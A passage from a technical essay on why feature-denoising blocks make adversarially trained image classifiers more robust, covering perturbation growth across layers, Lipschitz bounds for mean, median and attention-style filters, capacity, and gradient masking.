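Here x is the clean image and x<sub>p</sub> is the perturbed one, so an E<sub>l</sub> of 0.5 means that the features changed by half their own size. A reasonable first test would be to measure E<sub>l</sub> before and after every denoising block, and at the same depths in a plain network. The test would be imperfect because E<sub>l</sub> also falls if a filter only strengthens features that the clean and adversarial images share.

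The paper itself reports E<sub>l</sub> for denoisers that clean the image before it reaches an ordinary Inception-v3. Two of them, an autoencoder and a U-net (which has extra links between layers of the same resolution), were trained to restore the clean pixels. On images attacked at ε = 16, the autoencoder cut the average distance from the clean image from 0.044 to 0.036, and the U-net cut it to 0.016. Yet accuracy was 36.7% with the autoencoder and only 13.8% with the U-net, slightly below the 14.4% with no denoiser.

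In measurements on 30 adversarial images, the little noise the U-net left grew from layer to layer, which explains its failure. At the top of the network, the noise was almost as large as for an untreated adversarial image. The guided denoiser, which had learned from the classifier's output instead of the pixels, produced images that were further from the clean pixels than the adversarial images had been. But the disturbance at the top was close to that caused by random noise, and accuracy was 69.2%. The attacker had no access to any of the denoisers. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) also found that denoising the image improved several classifiers only a little.

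In these experiments, the amount of noise removed predicted robustness poorly, probably because a network amplifies some perturbations far more than others. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) compared adversarial perturbations with random ones of the same size and found that the adversarial ones grew faster from layer to layer. In the network's third stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end. There, the adversarial perturbations were unusually closely aligned with the direction that the stage's last residual block amplifies most.

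The growth may also be concentrated in a few places. Across 12 dataset-model combinations, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) found that attacks caused unusually large jumps between layers much more often than harmless changes to the image did. The largest jump often accounted for most of the total growth.

If ResNet-152 behaves in the same way, four well-placed blocks could help substantially, but they would have to remove the right part of the noise. A filter that removes 90% of a perturbation may achieve little if the remaining 10% lies in the direction that the next layers amplify most. The filters themselves only average over positions, so the learned weights would have to target that direction.

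### How far can a filter enlarge a change?

A white-box attacker can look for changes that a filter lets through or even enlarges. The standard measure of this risk is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le K\, \|u - v\|$$

holds for all inputs u and v. A filter with K = 1 never makes a change larger, and one with K below 1 always makes it smaller.

If we measure a change by the largest difference it makes to any single activation, the mean filter has K = 1, because an average of nine changes cannot exceed the largest of them. The median filter also has K = 1, because if no value rises by more than t, the median can't rise by more than t either.

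However, neither filter is guaranteed to shrink a change. Averaging nine values cuts independent random noise to a third of its typical size, but it does not shrink a change that has the same sign at all nine positions.

The rest of the block removes the guarantee that changes do not grow. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) bound the Lipschitz constant of any layer with a skip connection, x + φ(x), by 1 plus that of φ. For a mean-filter block, the worst-case amplification is above 1 unless W is zero.

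To see why, suppose that W simply multiplies every channel by a number w. If w is positive, a uniform change of 1 becomes 1 + w. If w is negative, the block shrinks small uniform changes, but the attacker can raise one position by 1 and lower its eight neighbours by 1. The average change is then −7/9, and for moderate values of w the change at the centre becomes 1 + 7|w|/9. With w = −0.5, the block halves a uniform change but enlarges the change at the centre by 39%. Letting W mix channels doesn't prevent this, because it only gives the attacker more activations to change.

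The non-local filters have no such constant even on their own. The dot-product version multiplies three features together, so doubling its input multiplies its output by eight. Suppose one channel has the value a at every position and the others are zero. The output in that channel is a³, and a small change made at every position is multiplied by 3a², which is 0.75 for a = 0.5 and 12 for a = 2. On a large grid, a change at a single position is multiplied by only about a², so an attacker gets three times the amplification by changing all positions together. The batch normalization that follows in the released code can't compensate during testing because its scale is fixed.

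The Gaussian version uses a softmax over dot products, which transformer research calls "dot-product self-attention". *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that this operation has no Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. Each output is a weighted average of the inputs, so it can't be larger than the largest of them, but a tiny change to one position can abruptly shift that position's weights.

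For example, take a large map with one channel and assume that the embeddings leave the features unchanged. One position has the value 0, and the others are split evenly between 0 and 10. The first position gives equal weight to all of them, so its output is about 5. Raising its value to 0.01 multiplies the weight of every 10 by e<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.105, and its output rises to 5.25, which is 25 times the change in the input. If the 10s were 100s, the output would rise from 50 to about 73, more than 2,000 times the change in the input. For values near zero, the filter multiplies a small change by roughly the variance of the features, which has no upper limit.

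Pixel values do have limits, and therefore so do the features of any trained network. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived a bound for n positions whose feature vectors have a length of at most R:

$$K \le \sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\big(\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n\big)^{1/2}$$

A combines the two embeddings, and V is the value embedding. The Gaussian filter has no value embedding, so its ‖V‖ is 1. The size of a change here is its Euclidean length over the whole map. For large features, the bound grows with R² and the square root of n.

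The filter can actually amplify a change by about the square root of n. If every position gives nearly all its weight to one strong activation, the filter copies any change in that activation to all n outputs. On the 3,136 positions of res2, this would make the total change about 56 times as large. The hardest inputs that Castin and colleagues constructed have this form, with one position that differs from n − 1 identical ones. The Gaussian filter can therefore nearly erase an isolated activation or spread it over the whole map, depending on the activation's strength and the embeddings. Real inputs may be less extreme. In the language model BERT, sensitivity on ordinary text grew more like the fourth root of n.

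None of the filters therefore guarantees protection against an attacker who can see it. They may still work in practice, because the attacker can't choose the features freely. Any change to them has to start as a pixel change of at most ε and pass through the earlier layers, and adversarial training penalizes weights that let the worst changes through.

Bounds of this kind are also very loose for a whole network. The usual bound multiplies the constants of all the layers, so 50 residual blocks with a constant of 1.1 each would give 117. If the other weights stay the same, adding denoising blocks can only raise that product, yet measured accuracy went up.

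### Capacity is more than a parameter count

The null blocks and the extra bottleneck blocks added similar numbers of weights and helped less than the filters, so parameter count alone can't explain the gain. But capacity also depends on what a network can compute with its weights. A 3×3 convolution moves information by one position, so it would take 55 of them to cross the res2 grid, and ResNet-152 has only three in that stage. A non-local filter connects all positions in one step, which might help the network compare an ambiguous local pattern with the rest of the object.

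Global mixing can't be the whole explanation either, because the local 3×3 mean filter also beat the null block under white-box attack, though it didn't clearly beat it on transferred images.

The best evidence that the blocks add capacity is that they raised clean accuracy after adversarial training but hardly at all after ordinary training. Deeper networks showed a similar pattern, which the noise-removal explanation does not directly predict. In their conclusion, Xie and colleagues suggest that the blocks may be better suited to modelling the distribution of adversarial images, which is close to the capacity explanation.

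When Qin and colleagues retrained a pair of networks at ε = 4, the blocks made little difference. This result is consistent with both explanations, because smaller perturbations are easier to fit, so extra capacity should matter less, and they also leave less noise to remove. Depth still helped at ε = 4, which suggests that there was still too little capacity, although going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 is a much larger change than adding four blocks.

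Two fairly simple experiments would help answer this question. The first would compare accuracy on attacked training images with and without the blocks, since extra capacity should raise it. Xie and colleagues report only validation accuracy. The second would switch off the filters in a trained network, as Gonçalves and colleagues did with their own layer. Accuracy would probably fall on all images, because the other layers have adapted to the filters. If it fell much further on attacked images than on clean ones, the filters would be doing something specific to adversarial noise.

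### Does PGD work less well against the blocks?

The mean filter is evidence against the view that the blocks hide gradients. Like the 1×1 convolution, it is linear, so the attacker's gradient passes through the block as easily as through any convolution, and the network still became more robust. The dot-product version also did nearly as well as the softmax version, even though it has no softmax to mask gradients. A softmax can in principle mask them when one position has almost all the weight, because small changes then barely move the weights and the gradient barely reflects what a larger change would do.

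Two earlier results suggest that the blocks' benefit does not come only from weakening the attack. Accuracy levelled off between 1000 and 2000 attack steps, and the network with blocks remained more accurate than the one without them on images from the 2017 attackers, who never used its gradients.

A milder form of masking is harder to rule out, because the denoising network's lead shrank under Gao and colleagues' strongest attacks and disappeared under MultiTargeted. Both networks collapsed under untargeted attack at ε = 16, so that result is not evidence for or against masking.

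The plain baseline may also involve some masking. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network lost 5.6 points when the attack tried every wrong class in turn instead of targeting the closest one, compared with 2.2 points for a network trained with their own method. They suggest that ordinary adversarial training may cause some masking.

Their measure of how far the loss departs from a straight line, γ, could help settle the question. For any permitted perturbation δ, they show that

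$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x)$$

In a network with masked gradients, the first term on the right can be small while γ is large, so the loss can rise steeply even when the gradient predicts little change. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, γ was around 10 for networks trained with one or two attack steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more.

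The 2018 networks were trained with 30 attack steps, so γ is probably small for both, but a difference in γ could still explain part of a three-point gap. Nobody seems to have compared γ for the two networks, although their weights are public and Qin and colleagues needed only 50 gradient steps per image to estimate it.
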